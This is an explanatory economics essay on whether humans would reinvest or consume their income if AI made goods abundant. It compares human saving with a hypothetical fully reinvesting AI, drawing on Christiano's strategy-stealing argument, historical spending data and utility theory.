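# How much would humans consume, and how much reinvest, if AI made goods abundant?

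## Why human consumption matters when AI can save everything

Artificial intelligence may in time do nearly all the work people now do, and do it more cheaply each year. Most goods would then cost very little. Wages would shrink as a share of total income, and most income would go to whoever owns capital, meaning the machines, land, buildings and companies that produce things. Humans own practically all capital today. Whether they would keep most of it depends partly on how much of their income they reinvest rather than spend on their own wants.

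This section compares humans with a patient AI, meaning an AI system, or an entity run by one, that holds wealth and reinvests nearly all it earns. Software does not need food or holidays, so an AI could in principle save everything, though a real one might turn out to have expensive wants, as humans certainly do. If people spend half their income every year and AI systems spend nothing, the AI systems' share of the world's wealth keeps rising, even without theft or conflict.

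AI systems do not yet own property the way a person does, but lawyers and officials have begun to draft legal forms that would let AI systems control it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, describe a company whose daily affairs an AI agent would manage. The company could hold and sell property, take on obligations and sue in its own name. It would have a single member, a person or another company, who must keep it adequately capitalised. Both writers are promoting the plan. Nay's firm leads the work with industry, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. The trial would exclude banking and end after 30 months. Quinn reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) that the bill was still a draft on 19 November 2026 and that nobody had introduced it in the legislature. *How to Count AIs*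 (2026) proposes a similar form, the "A-corp", which humans would own and which would accumulate resources if it did well. Companies like these would become patient AIs only if their owners left the profits in them.

### Christiano's "other preferences"

The worry about human spending grew out of a broader worry that AI systems with aims different from ours might outcompete us. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described a premise under which they would not. It holds that whatever an unaligned AI could do to shape the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much flexible influence, meaning resources and power whose use can be decided later. For example, if the AI gets ahead by building factories, people can have their own AI build factories too. Christiano assumed this for the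 sake of argument and listed ways it could fail.

Christiano's eleventh point, "Other preferences", is that humans want things besides influence. Suppose humans hold 99% of all resources and unaligned AI holds 1%, but humans devote only a tenth of theirs to the long run. Then 9.9% of the world's resources serve long-run human aims and 1% serve the AI's. The AI has 1% of all resources but 0.01 / 0.109, or a little over 9%, of those devoted to the long run. Christiano rounds this to 10%.

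Christiano calls this a one-time advantage. The AI's influence jumps because humans have earmarked most of what they own for other purposes. After that, the tenth they set aside can grow as fast as the AI's holdings, so the AI does not gain again the next year.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist replying in the comments, found this too glib. Dai suggested that people might, after enough reflection, wish they had given the long run far more weight, in which case even a single loss of this kind could forfeit much of the universe's potential value. Christiano replied that he also worried about people who neither understand nor care about the long-term future, and especially that they would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

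The timing of spending creates a further difficulty. People usually earn, spend some, and then earn again on what is left, rather than dividing their fortune once between living expenses and the future. If their spending rises with their wealth, the AI gains a little on them every year, and those gains compound.

### How the gap compounds

Write *H* for human wealth and *C* for what humans consume in a year. The return, *r*, is what a unit of invested wealth earns in a year, as a fraction of that wealth. Humans earn *rH*, consume *C* and reinvest the rest, so:

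growth rate of human wealth = *r* − *C*/*H*

If a patient AI earns the same return and consumes nothing, its wealth grows at *r*. Human wealth grows at *r* − *C*/*H*, so the ratio of human to AI wealth shrinks at the rate *C*/*H*, regardless of *r*. This difference in growth rates due to human consumption is the consumption gap.

The share of income consumed, *C* divided by *rH*, is often easier to think about. The consumption gap equals this share multiplied by *r*, so consuming even a small share of income can open a large gap when returns are high. Consuming 10% of income opens a gap of one percentage point a year if *r* is 10%, and ten points if *r* is 100%.

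If *r* = 10% with continuous compounding, the patient AI's wealth multiplies about 148 times in 50 years. Humans who consume 10% of their income see their wealth grow at 9% a year and multiply 90 times, so the human-to-AI wealth ratio falls to about 0.61 of its starting value. If they consume 50%, their wealth grows at 5% a year and multiplies 12 times, and the ratio falls to about 0.08 of its starting value. If the ratio starts at Christiano's 99 to 1 and humans consume 50%, the AI's share of all wealth rises from 1% to 11% in 50 years. That is about the size of his one-time jump, but the share keeps rising and reaches 60% after 100 years.

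Even the free spenders in this example end up 12 times as rich, and the gap may not matter at all to someone who only wants a comfortable life. But it affects who decides what happens to most of the world's resources.

The calculations leave out wages, which would be absurd today but may not be later, as the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. So far, capital has needed workers. When the rich accumulate more capital, each extra machine has fewer workers to use it, so returns fall and wages rise, which counteracts the growing inequality. Once machines can replace workers, this no longer happens. Income then comes almost entirely from investments, and anyone who persistently saves more than others gets further and further ahead. If a family spends its fortune today, its children can earn another, but in the fully automated economy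 Trammell and Patel describe, neither the spender nor the heirs could catch up.

The calculations also assume that humans and AIs earn the same rate of return, *r*, which may not be true. A reader of the essay objected that AIs will probably end up owning the capital anyway, because a fast transition creates new kinds of capital and the AIs will know best which kinds to buy. Humans could then fall behind even if they consumed nothing, because their returns would be lower, and thrift would close that gap only by luck.

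*Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) contains a theorem about a model economy whose members differ in their tastes and beliefs. In the long run only one member survives, meaning that its consumption approaches that of the whole economy. The survivor is the one with the lowest "survival index", a complicated function of several traits, including attitude to risk and over- or under-confidence. When people's habits are strong enough, the most risk-averse member survives. A small lasting difference can therefore decide who survives, but it need not be a difference in thrift, so a patient AI that invested badly could lose out to humans who consumed freely.

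### What one more unit is worth

How much humans would consume depends on how much they benefit from consuming more. Economists call the benefit from one more unit of consumption marginal utility. It normally falls as people get richer. A second coat, for example, is worth less to its owner than the first. The elasticity of marginal utility, η (eta), is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by one per cent. A person with a high η who already consumes a lot gains little from consuming more.

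The time discount rate, ρ (rho), is the yearly rate at which a person discounts future benefits just because they come later. With ρ at 2%, a pleasure a year from now counts for about 98% of the same pleasure today. In the standard theory, how much a person saves depends on *r*, η and ρ.

Satiation is the state in which consuming more adds nothing, or almost nothing, to a person's benefit. A satiation point is a definite level of consumption beyond which more adds nothing at all. Whether people satiate, and how abruptly, depends on the shape of their utility function. Three shapes recur in arguments about abundance.

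Economists usually assume constant elasticity, which means that η is the same for the poor and the rich, and marginal utility is proportional to consumption raised to the power −η. If η is 1, which gives logarithmic utility, doubling consumption halves the value of a further unit. If η is 2, doubling cuts it to a quarter. The value of a further unit never reaches zero. Someone twice as rich faces the same choice between consuming now and later at twice the scale, and so consumes the same share of their wealth. This applies at any level of wealth, including a trillionaire's, so the consumption gap stays open indefinitely. It does so even when η is above 1 and total utility has an upper limit.

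The benefit from consumption behaves differently if it approaches a ceiling exponentially. Trammell gives an example in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The benefit from *K* units of machine-made goods is 10(1 − e^−*K*), so it can never exceed 10. Five units give 9.93, and another five add less than 0.07. Here η equals *K* instead of staying constant, so as consumption grows, each further 1% increase reduces the value of an extra unit by a larger percentage. A person with these tastes always wants slightly more of these goods, but would soon have better uses for nearly all of a growing income.

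At a hard satiation point, marginal utility drops to zero and stays there. The economist Alex Imas gives a simple example in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, retelling a parable that Tom Cunningham suggested to him. An island has 100 workers and 10 owners of nets and ladders, and the only goods are fish and coconuts. The owners are wealthy, but they are full after 10 of each a day. Imas uses the parable to ask a different question, which is whether demand disappears when the nets start to work by themselves.

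A hard satiation point brings back Christiano's one-time advantage. Suppose humans begin by consuming 10% of their income and never want more than that amount. Their wealth grows while their spending stays fixed, so *C*/*H* falls towards zero. With a constant *r*, the human-to-AI ratio levels off at 0.90 of its starting value. In effect, humans have set aside a tenth of their wealth to fund their consumption forever, while the other nine-tenths compound as fast as the AI's wealth. If they begin by consuming 50% of their income, the ratio levels off at half its starting value. That loss is real but bounded, whereas the ratio falls towards zero if humans keep consuming half of a growing income.

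### Transfers and drains

Some human spending is a transfer, which moves wealth from one human to another. Trammell and Patel imagine quadrillionaires who bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. If one human pays another a fortune for a summer there, humans together can still reinvest as much as before. Spending is a drain when it uses up resources or pays an AI owner, because it lowers what humans together can reinvest. A banquet that robots grow, fly in and cook is largely a drain, since the energy and machine time could have gone into building more machines. Rent for the beach is also a drain if it goes to a patient AI.

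When *H* stands for the wealth of all humans, *C* should include only drains. The correction can be large. Suppose humans spend half of what their wealth earns, but four-fifths of that spending goes to other humans, who invest it. The drain is then only 10% of income. After 50 years at a 10% return, the ratio is 0.61 of its starting value, compared with 0.08 if all the spending were a drain. The recipients may spend the money instead of investing it, because a transfer only passes on the decision about whether to save.

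This matters most for two kinds of spending that a rich society might favour. People value positional goods, like the best beach or the highest penthouse, for how their holding compares with other people's. They value human-provided services, like concerts, partly because a human performs them. Much of the money spent on both can end up with other humans. Some other spending hardly counts as consumption. Trammell and Patel, discussing laws that would force the rich to spend, point out that some of them might comply by paying for research and development, which is close to investment.

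### Cheap wants or growing wants

One answer is that once AI makes food, housing, medicine and entertainment nearly free, people will spend a small share of their income on everything they want for themselves and reinvest the rest, so the consumption gap will be negligible. The opposite answer is that spending will keep pace with income, because people who have enough of one thing start to want another, so the gap will be large.

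In Imas's island example, the owners stop at 10 coconuts. But in *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that people whose basic needs are met turn to relationships, status and exclusivity, and that a growing share of spending will go to these. Both can be true, since a person can have had enough fish and still want to outbid a neighbour. The two ideas have different implications for reinvestment, but the difference is smaller than one might think if the neighbour receives the money.

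In the Forethought essay, Trammell finds it hard to deny that the benefit from any fixed list of ordinary goods has an upper bound, no matter how high their quality. But he doubts that everyone's benefit is bounded for extra years of life, goods nobody has invented yet, or philanthropy, which can be an aim that can always use more resources.

At a 10% return, humans who consume 2% of their income would take about 350 years to see their wealth halve relative to that of an AI that saves everything. If they consumed half their income, it would take 14 years.

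## Do human wants run out?

People who argue about whether human wants run out often mix up three claims: that a person can have enough of a particular good, such as bread; that a person can have enough of everything on sale today; and that a person could have enough of everything anyone might ever invent. The evidence for the first is very good, but it does little to support the two broader claims, because someone with enough bread can spend the rest of their money on shoes.

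### Food

In 1857 Ernst Engel, a statistician from Saxony, studied the household budgets of Belgian working families. Families on poor relief spent 71% of their budget on food, while the most comfortable group spent 62%. Engel concluded that poorer families spend a larger share of their budget on food. Economists call this Engel's law, and it is one of the most durable regularities in economics.

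In the United States, richer households spend more on food, but it takes a smaller share of their income. The US Department of Agriculture's *Food spending as a share of income declines as income rises* gives averages for 2024. The poorest fifth of households spent $5,498 on food, or 33.0% of their income before tax. The richest fifth spent $16,989, or 6.4%. These figures imply that the richest fifth had about 16 times the income of the poorest fifth but spent only about three times as much on food.

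The same thing happened as the whole country got richer. Americans spent 16.8% of their disposable income on food in 1960 and 9.9% in 2000, according to USDA's *Average share of income spent on total food in the United States*. The share has hardly moved since, because people who had enough to eat started paying others to cook for them. Spending on groceries has kept falling, from 13.3% of disposable income in 1960 to 4.8% in 2025, but spending on restaurants and other meals out rose from 3.6% to 4.9%, according to USDA's *U.S. consumers spent 9.7 percent of their disposable personal income on food*.

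Engel's families did not save what they no longer needed for food, either. The comfortable families earned 1,198 francs a year, more than twice the 565 earned by those on relief, and they spent 1,214. They spent a larger share of their budget on clothes, tools, health and recreation. These were workers in the 1850s, and owners of capital might behave quite differently, but the example shows that we can infer little about saving from a falling food share.

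### Light

Artificial light is a favourite example of a want that technology has satisfied. In the 1990s the economist William Nordhaus measured the light from a wood fire and a Roman oil lamp. As the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* explains, he wanted to find the price of light itself, whatever technology produced it. He expressed that price as the hours of work needed to buy a given amount of light, measured in lumen-hours. A candle gives about 13 lumen-hours for each hour it burns. HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* reports Nordhaus's estimates that buying 1,000 lumen-hours took 5.4 hours of work in 1800 and less than half a second in 1992, a fall of more than 40,000-fold.

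Meanwhile, the share of income that a typical middle-class urban household spent on light fell from about 4% in 1800 to less than 1% in the 1990s, according to econlife's *The light side of economic growth* (2018). Imas concludes that demand for light is finite, because the price fell 40,000-fold but people did not use 40,000 times as much, and lighting became a tiny part of the economy.

The British figures complicate this. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) reconstructs the price and use of candles, gas, kerosene and electric light over three centuries. It adjusts prices for inflation instead of converting them into hours of work, and finds that the price of lighting fell 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000. British incomes rose almost tenfold over the same period, so the price relative to income fell about 30,000-fold, which fits Nordhaus's figure fairly well.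 In the table, money is in pounds of the year 2000, and the last column is the price times the amount used, divided by income.

| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours | Thousand lumen-hours used per person | Income per person | Share of income spent on light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1.1 | £1,750 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13 | £1,500 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | 255 | £3,200 | 2.0% |
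| 1950 | £18 | 3,100 | £5,400 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13,000 | £17,000 | 0.2% |

Light became about 30 times cheaper during the nineteenth century, and people responded by spending a larger share of their income on it. Fouquet and Pearson put the share before 1850 closer to 1% than the table does, but they also find that it had doubled by about 1850. The share didn't fall clearly below its starting level until the later twentieth century. Light use per person also rose about 12,000-fold. Because the population grew too, total use rose 40,000-fold, which matches Nordhaus's price figure only by coincidence.

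A good's price elasticity is the percentage by which people use more of it when its price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is above one, total spending on the good rises as it gets cheaper. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that the price elasticity of light reached 1.7 in the 1860s and stayed between about 0.4 and 0.8 for most of the twentieth century. The response to income changed even more. In the 1890s, people used about 35% more light when their income rose by 10%, but by 2000 they used only about 3% more. They suggest that dim light had only helped people get through their chores, whereas good light let them work, study and see friends in the evening, habits that took decades to become ordinary. They acknowledge that the elasticities may partly be artefacts of their method, and they discarded some estimates for the 1850s and 1860s that made no sense. But the rise and fall in the share of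 budgets spent on light can be seen without the elasticities.

People eventually had all the light they wanted, or close to it, but only after a long period in which cheaper light led them to spend more on it. An observer in 1880 could reasonably have concluded that people would always want more light. If AI makes some service 30 times cheaper, people could draw the same mistaken conclusion from the first few years of data.

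### Limits that move

An Engel curve plots what households spend on a good against their income or total spending. Where the curve goes flat, richer households spend no more on the good than slightly poorer ones, which looks like satiation. In *Escaping Satiation Dynamics*, Chai and Moneta (2014) drew these curves for 18 kinds of spending, from beef to telephone services, using price-adjusted data from British household surveys in 1974, 1986 and 2001. In 1974 all 18 curves went flat somewhere, although only five passed a stricter test that allowed for statistical error. By 2001 four curves no longer went flat anywhere, and only three passed the stricter test.

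In many cases the level of spending at which the curve flattened had risen. For clothing it had nearly quadrupled. Telephone services were among the five that passed the stricter test in 1974, when richer households apparently had all the telephone service they wanted. Then companies started selling answering machines, mobile phones and internet access, and spending rose rapidly again. Some limits fell, including those for sugar and newspapers. The limit for milk fell to about a fifth of its old level.

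Chai and Moneta tested the idea that companies respond to a satiated market by developing new products, as sweetener makers did when people started to worry about sugar. They call their evidence tentative. Rising inequality and changes in relative prices could also have shifted the curves, and the surveys include few of the richest households, which matter most here. Still, a flat Engel curve seems to reflect what was on sale in a particular year at least as much as a limit to human wants.

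### Keynes and the 15-hour week

The best-known argument that people could have enough of everything is John Maynard Keynes's essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Writing early in the Great Depression, Keynes tried to look a hundred years ahead. He distinguished absolute needs, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, from relative needs, which we feel only because satisfying them makes us superior to other people. He allowed that relative needs might be insatiable, but thought that people might soon satisfy their absolute needs, in the sense that they would rather devote their remaining energy to "non-economic purposes".

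Keynes expected living standards in "progressive countries" to be four to eight times as high by 2030, if there were no important wars and no important increase in population. He also imagined that people would still work 15 hours a week, mainly because they would be unhappy with nothing to do.

Keynes's income forecast was good. Britain's output per person was 3.7 times its 1930 level by 2001, despite a world war, and has since passed the bottom of his forecast range. But the 15-hour week he predicted has not arrived. AIER, an American economics institute, calculates that British workers had about 65.5 waking hours a week away from work around 1930. Keynes's forecast would have raised that to 97, an increase of 48%, and workers have gained about half of the extra hours.

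Some of the leisure Keynes predicted came as longer retirement rather than a shorter working week. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, finds that the hours a person in Britain could expect to spend on leisure and unpaid work at home over a lifetime rose by 58% between 1931 and 2011, more than Keynes would have expected. People live longer and spend many more years in retirement. Crafts estimates that a 20-year-old man in 1881 could expect to spend 49% of his remaining waking hours at work, compared with 20% in 2011. People who want a long retirement have to save for it, which is hard to do on 15 hours of work a week.

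Another explanation is that most people never received the money. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, which is also when working hours stopped falling. That probably explains part of why the 15-hour week never arrived. But if it were the whole explanation, the well-off should have cut back to 15 hours, and well-paid professionals generally haven't.

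The remaining explanation is that people wanted more than Keynes expected. Output per person nearly quadrupled between 1930 and 2001 while people worked fewer hours, so an hour of work produced at least 3.7 times as much in 2001 as in 1930. On a rough calculation, a 15-hour week in 2001 would have paid for more than the average living standard of 1930. Almost everyone preferred to work longer and buy central heating, cars, foreign holidays and televisions. Some of this spending was rivalry with the neighbours, but a warm bedroom is pleasant regardless of what the neighbours have.

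But Keynes's prediction is not a good test for a world in which machines do the work. He asked whether people would give up leisure to consume more. People who live on income from capital don't have to work for it, so they choose between consuming it and reinvesting it. Someone who would work more than 15 hours a week to consume more could still reinvest most of a trillion dollars.

The opposite problem is that satiated people may not care to reinvest. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes hoped that once people had enough, they would stop admiring the accumulation of wealth and see the love of money as a kind of illness. He made fun of the "purposive" man, who never eats his jam today because he is always saving it for tomorrow. A patient AI would save in the same way. Keynes's contented humans might leave their money in a fund, where it would compound without any effort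 from them, but they might also give it away or stop paying attention to who controlled it.

Keynes calculated that £40,000 of the treasure Francis Drake took from Spain in 1580, growing at 3.25% a year, would have become roughly the £4 billion Britain held in foreign investments in 1930. Those investments earned about 6.5% a year, and Britain consumed half of that. If it had reinvested everything at the same return, the £40,000 would on paper have grown to about £150 trillion over the same 350 years. No economy could have absorbed such a sum, and returns would have collapsed long before then.

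### Happiness and the logarithm of income

If people had enough at some level of income, one might expect those above it to be no happier than those just below. Psychologists and economists have long looked for such a level.

In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton thought they had found an income above which more money doesn't improve people's moods. They analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily survey of Americans. When respondents rated their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, ratings rose with income across the whole range. But when the survey asked about feelings on the previous day, such as enjoyment, sadness and stress, people earning more than about $75,000 a year reported feeling no better than those earning $75,000.

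The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth got a different result in 2021. He used a phone app to ask some 33,000 employed Americans how they felt at random moments, and collected about 1.7 million reports. Their mood kept improving with income well beyond $75,000, with no sign of levelling off.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why they disagreed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as a neutral partner. In their 2023 reanalysis of Killingsworth's data, they found that mood stopped improving with income only among roughly the unhappiest fifth of people, at around $100,000. For most others, mood kept rising with income, and for the happiest it rose faster above that level. Kahneman and Deaton had mostly measured unhappiness, because their questions could separate unhappy people from the rest but could barely distinguish degrees of happiness.

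In 2024 Killingsworth extended the comparison to people worth millions of dollars, who were clearly more satisfied than people earning over $500,000 a year. The gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times as large as the gap between people on middle and low incomes.

People in richer countries also tend to be more satisfied with their lives. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson finds a correlation of about 0.8 between a country's average life satisfaction and the logarithm of its income per person. Within each of the 25 largest countries, satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income at a similar rate. Stevenson sees no clear point at which more income stops raising satisfaction, though she adds that this does not prove there will never be one.

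The logarithm is easy to misread. If wellbeing *W* depends on income *y* as

*W* = *a* + *b* ln *y*

then each doubling of income adds the same amount to *W*. Going from $50,000 to $100,000 helps as much as going from $5 million to $10 million, although the second step costs a hundred times as many dollars. The benefit of one more dollar is *b*/*y*, so a straight line on a logarithmic chart means that extra money helps less and less but never stops helping.

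If reported wellbeing were the same as the utility in economists' models, this would correspond to an η of 1, and people would keep consuming the same share of their wealth however rich they became. But there are good reasons not to assume the two are the same. A survey scale stops at 10, so the line must eventually bend unless people change what they mean by a 10. We also don't know whether going from 7 to 8 is the same improvement as going from 4 to 5, and without knowing that, we can infer little about η from the shape of the curve. Economists usually estimate η from people's choices instead.

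A more basic problem is that these studies compare wellbeing with income or wealth, not consumption. A founder worth $10 billion may be happy because of the security, the prestige and the company they founded, while spending a tiny fraction of the money. So more money could keep making people happier even if they reinvested nearly all of it. People can also keep spending, out of habit or rivalry, on things that don't make them happier. And the studies mostly compare different people, so some of the pattern may arise because cheerful people earn more, or because something else makes people both cheerful and rich.

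Stevenson also reports that people in poor countries are more likely than people in rich ones to say their lives have an important purpose or meaning, partly because they are more religious. Some of what people want most may not be for sale, and such wants do not use up income.

The happiness studies are therefore useful mainly as evidence against the idea that ordinary prosperity already satiates people. They are much less useful for predicting what someone would do with a thousand times today's income.

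### The economist in Mongolia

People may also come to want goods that do not exist yet. Imas gives the examples of air conditioning, international travel, cosmetic surgery and video games, which earlier generations never imagined and so could not have wanted. In a Forethought essay, Trammell turns this observation into an argument about utility functions.

Trammell imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, where people produce horses, cheese and yurts, and a few sing for a living. The economist reasons that Mongolians will get better at producing these goods until everyone has plenty. After that, anyone would rather hear another song than double their stock of horses again. Because singing will still take as much labour as ever, the economist concludes that people will spend nearly all their income on songs in the long run.

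A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on songs compared with everything else. The economist was right that people can benefit only so much from horses, cheese and yurts, but people then invented cars and smartphones, and a smartphone does things that no number of horses can.

Trammell puts this in a formula. Let *K* be the amount of machine-made goods a person consumes, and *N* the ceiling on the benefit that goods of the kinds already invented can give. Then

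benefit = *N*(1 − e^(−*K*/*N*))

Here the ceiling can rise, because *N* increases whenever someone invents a good that offers something new. Since η equals *K*/*N*, it rises only if consumption grows faster than *N*. Suppose *N* is 10 and *K* is 50. One more unit is then worth about 0.007. If *K* doubles and *N* stays the same, one more unit is worth about 0.00005. If *N* doubles too, one more unit is still worth about 0.007, and the person is as keen to consume more as before.

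Trammell expects *N* to keep rising for an extremely long time, because it has risen for so long and because superintelligent machines will be able to do the inventing. He concedes that no law guarantees it. Oil started out as a lamp fuel, and as it became plentiful people found so many new uses for it, from jet engines to plastics, that its share of the economy grew. But where water is plentiful, people just spend less on it.

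Computing offers evidence for both answers. In a podcast conversation with Trammell and Imas, Patel says that the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. Trammell offers a gloomy version of Moore's law, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months because we are running out of uses for it. But Patel also says that renting one of Nvidia's H100 chips, which companies use to run AI, costs more now than it did three years ago, even though better chips exist, because AI gave people a new use for computation. Trammell says that whether human wants run out "could go either way", though he still predicts that new goods will give people more to want.

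One objection is that past invention cannot show that the ceiling will always rise. Many of the great inventions relieved cold, hunger, disease, drudgery or distance, and such problems may run out. We also have only one history to learn from. Someone in 1900 who had watched British demand for light grow for a century could have argued that demand would keep growing, and would have been wrong about light, though not about goods in general.

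The Mongolian example also fits the question of saving less well than it fits Trammell's question, which was whether human labour would keep its share of income. For Trammell's question, it is enough that people spend their money on something other than songs, whether that is cars and phones or factories and power stations. The example therefore doesn't show whether people will consume their growing income or reinvest it.

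A higher ceiling need not cost more to reach, either. A smartphone replaces a camera, a map, a record collection and a shelf of encyclopaedias, and costs less than all of them together. Trammell also gives a version of the formula for this case, *N*(1 − e^(−*K*)), although his main argument uses the other one. Here inventions make life better, but five units of goods bring a person more than 99% of the way to the ceiling, however high it is. If *K* rises from 5 to 10 while *N* doubles from 10 to 20, the value of one more unit falls from 0.07 to less than 0.001. People with these tastes would have ever better lives and still reinvest nearly everything once they were rich enough. Spending would keep pace with income only if inventors kept coming up with things that were expensive as well as good.

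New and expensive wants would also have to appear quickly. British income per person grew by a little over 1% a year between 1800 and 2000, doubling about every 60 years, and people found new things to want at roughly that speed. Wealth that compounds at 10% a year doubles every seven years. To keep up, new wants would have to appear about nine times as fast as they did during those two centuries. AI systems might well invent goods that fast. But people would still have only about 16 waking hours a day to enjoy them, so the goods would have to cost more and more per hour of use or give people more time, for example by lengthening their lives.

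## How very high returns change saving

For people who still want plenty of things, the return on investments affects when they choose to have them. If investments earn 5% a year, someone who gives up a $1,000 holiday can afford a $1,050 holiday next year. If investments earn 100%, next year's holiday can cost $2,000. The bigger reward for waiting encourages people to save, which economists call the substitution effect. But a higher return also makes everyone with investments richer, so they can afford to spend more today, which is called the income effect.

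If AI pushed returns up to 30% or 100% a year, owners of capital could spend either more or less of their wealth, because the two effects work in opposite directions. Which one happens depends mainly on η, which measures how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption rises.

How people respond to high returns also depends on whether they expect wages. *Robust Comparative Statics for the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution* (2022) explains that a higher interest rate lowers the present value of income people have yet to earn, which weakens the income effect and makes them more likely to cut their spending. People who live entirely on investments have no future wages to lose value. If AI eliminates most wages, high returns may therefore do less to encourage saving among owners of capital than they would among today's workers.

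### A rule for saving

Imagine a person who expects to live for a very long time, lives on investments and cares only about their own consumption. They can consume one more unit now, or invest it and consume 1 + *r* units next year. In the best plan, they have nothing to gain by moving a unit from one year to another. Waiting a year earns *r*, and impatience takes back ρ, so marginal utility has to fall by *r* − ρ a year to cancel what remains. Since each 1% rise in consumption lowers marginal utility by η%,

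growth rate of consumption = (*r* − ρ)/η

Economists call this the Ramsey rule. With *r* at 30%, ρ at 1% and η at 2, consumption grows by 14.5% a year.

If η is constant, the person consumes the same fraction of their wealth however rich they become, so their wealth has to grow as fast as their consumption. As before, wealth *H* grows at *r* − *C*/*H* when its owner consumes *C* a year. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

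*C*/*H* = (ρ + (η − 1)*r*)/η

This is also the consumption gap between the person and a patient AI that earns the same return. Dividing by *r* gives the share of income consumed:

*C*/(*rH*) = 1 − 1/η + ρ/(η*r*)

With ρ at 1%, the shares are as follows.

| Return | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 47% | 60% |
| 30% | 3% | 36% | 52% |
| 100% | 1% | 34% | 50.5% |

As the return rises, ρ/(η*r*) shrinks towards zero and the share of income consumed approaches 1 − 1/η. This limit is zero if η is 1, a third if η is 1.5 and a half if η is 2. Someone with an η of 2 never reinvests more than half their income, even at a return of 1,000%.

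Suppose someone has $1 million and the return rises from 5% to 30%, so their annual income rises from $50,000 to $300,000. If η is 1, they still spend $10,000 a year, because the income and substitution effects cancel. If η is 2, their annual spending rises from $30,000 to $155,000. They also save more, but they consume a larger fraction of their wealth.

If η is above 1, a higher return lowers the share of income a person consumes but widens the consumption gap. With an η of 2, the gap is 3 percentage points at a 5% return, 15.5 points at 30% and 50.5 points at 100%. The person's wealth relative to a patient AI's would halve in 23 years at a 5% return, but in less than a year and a half at 100%. With an η of 1, the gap is 1 point at any return, and the person's relative wealth would take 69 years to halve.

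### Why satiation can discourage saving

Under the formula, people save less the faster their marginal utility falls (the higher η is). This is the opposite of the common argument that the rich will save because they gain very little from consuming more. With an η of 10 and a 30% return, a person would consume 90% of their income.

This is because the person reinvests only to consume later, when they will be richer still. Someone who reinvests everything for ten years at 30% becomes about 20 times as rich. Each unit they gave up has become 20 units, but if η is 2, each of those is worth only a 400th as much to them as a unit is today, so together they are worth a twentieth of the unit given up. If η is 1, each is worth a twentieth as much, so the 20 units together are worth the same as the one given up, before any discount for impatience.

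If η is 0.5, each later unit is worth more than a fifth of a unit today, so waiting is well worth it. The same is true ten years later, and again after that. Once *r* is higher than ρ/(1 − η), which here is only 2%, the formula gives negative consumption, which is impossible. No best plan exists, because the person can improve any plan by postponing consumption further, but if they always postpone it, they never consume anything. A real person with such tastes would presumably save like a patient AI until they gave up waiting, perhaps because they were getting old.

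The formula assumes a constant η, but people whose benefit from consumption has a ceiling may save even less. Take exponential utility, where marginal utility is proportional to e^(−α*C*) and α sets how sharply it falls. Since η then equals α*C*, consumption under the Ramsey rule grows by a fixed amount each year, (*r* − ρ)/α, instead of a fixed percentage. To pay for that, the person only has to add a fixed amount to their wealth each year:

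yearly saving = (*r* − ρ)/(α*r*)

Under Trammell's function 10(1 − e^(−*C*)), where α is 1, a person earning a 30% return saves about 0.97 units a year, whatever their income. They consume 90% of an income of 10 units and 99.9% of an income of 1,000. Their wealth grows by about one unit a year, while the patient AI's wealth compounds at 30%.

The person consumes the last of those thousand units even though it gives them practically no benefit, because consumption is the only thing in the model that benefits them. Investing the unit would only let them consume more later, when they will have even less use for it.

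Someone with a hard satiation point of 10 units a year and an income of 1,000 will consume 10. Standard theory does not determine what they do with the other 990. Like Keynes's contented humans, they might invest it, give it away or forget about it. They may want a reserve in case returns fall, but only a limited one. A satiated population will keep most of its share of wealth relative to patient AI only if it invests its surplus, and satiation gives it no reason to do so.

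### Adding a reason to hold wealth

Besides wanting wealth for their own consumption, people may value it for its own sake or for an open-ended aim, such as creating more happy lives. Suppose a person values each unit they reinvest at a constant λ (lambda), which includes everything they expect that unit to achieve eventually. They will consume until consuming one more unit is worth only λ to them, and reinvest the rest.

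With Trammell's function, marginal utility is 10e^(−*C*). If λ is 0.1, consumption stops where

10e^(−*C*) = 0.1, so *C* = ln 100 ≈ 4.6

The person's income does not appear in this condition, so their consumption stays at 4.6 units as their income rises. That is 92% of an income of 5 units, 4.6% of an income of 100, and less than 0.05% of an income of 10,000.

If λ were a million times smaller, the person would stop at about 18 units of consumption instead of 4.6. So even someone who cares only faintly about the distant future would reinvest nearly everything once they were rich enough, as long as their benefit from consumption levelled off this sharply.

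With a constant η, a weak motive has much less effect. Suppose marginal utility is *C* raised to the power −η and λ is one ten-millionth. Consumption stops rising at 10 million units if η is 1, and at about 3,200 if η is 2. So when people have something else to do with their money, those whose marginal utility falls faster save more, as common sense suggests. A higher return also clearly encourages saving in this case, because getting richer does not lower λ, while each reinvested unit may achieve more.

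But λ may not stay constant. The value of reinvesting may fall as wealth grows, for example once a person whose great ambition was to endow a museum has done so. If it falls more slowly than the value of consuming, the share of income consumed still shrinks towards zero. If it falls faster, the person goes back to spending most of their income on themselves.

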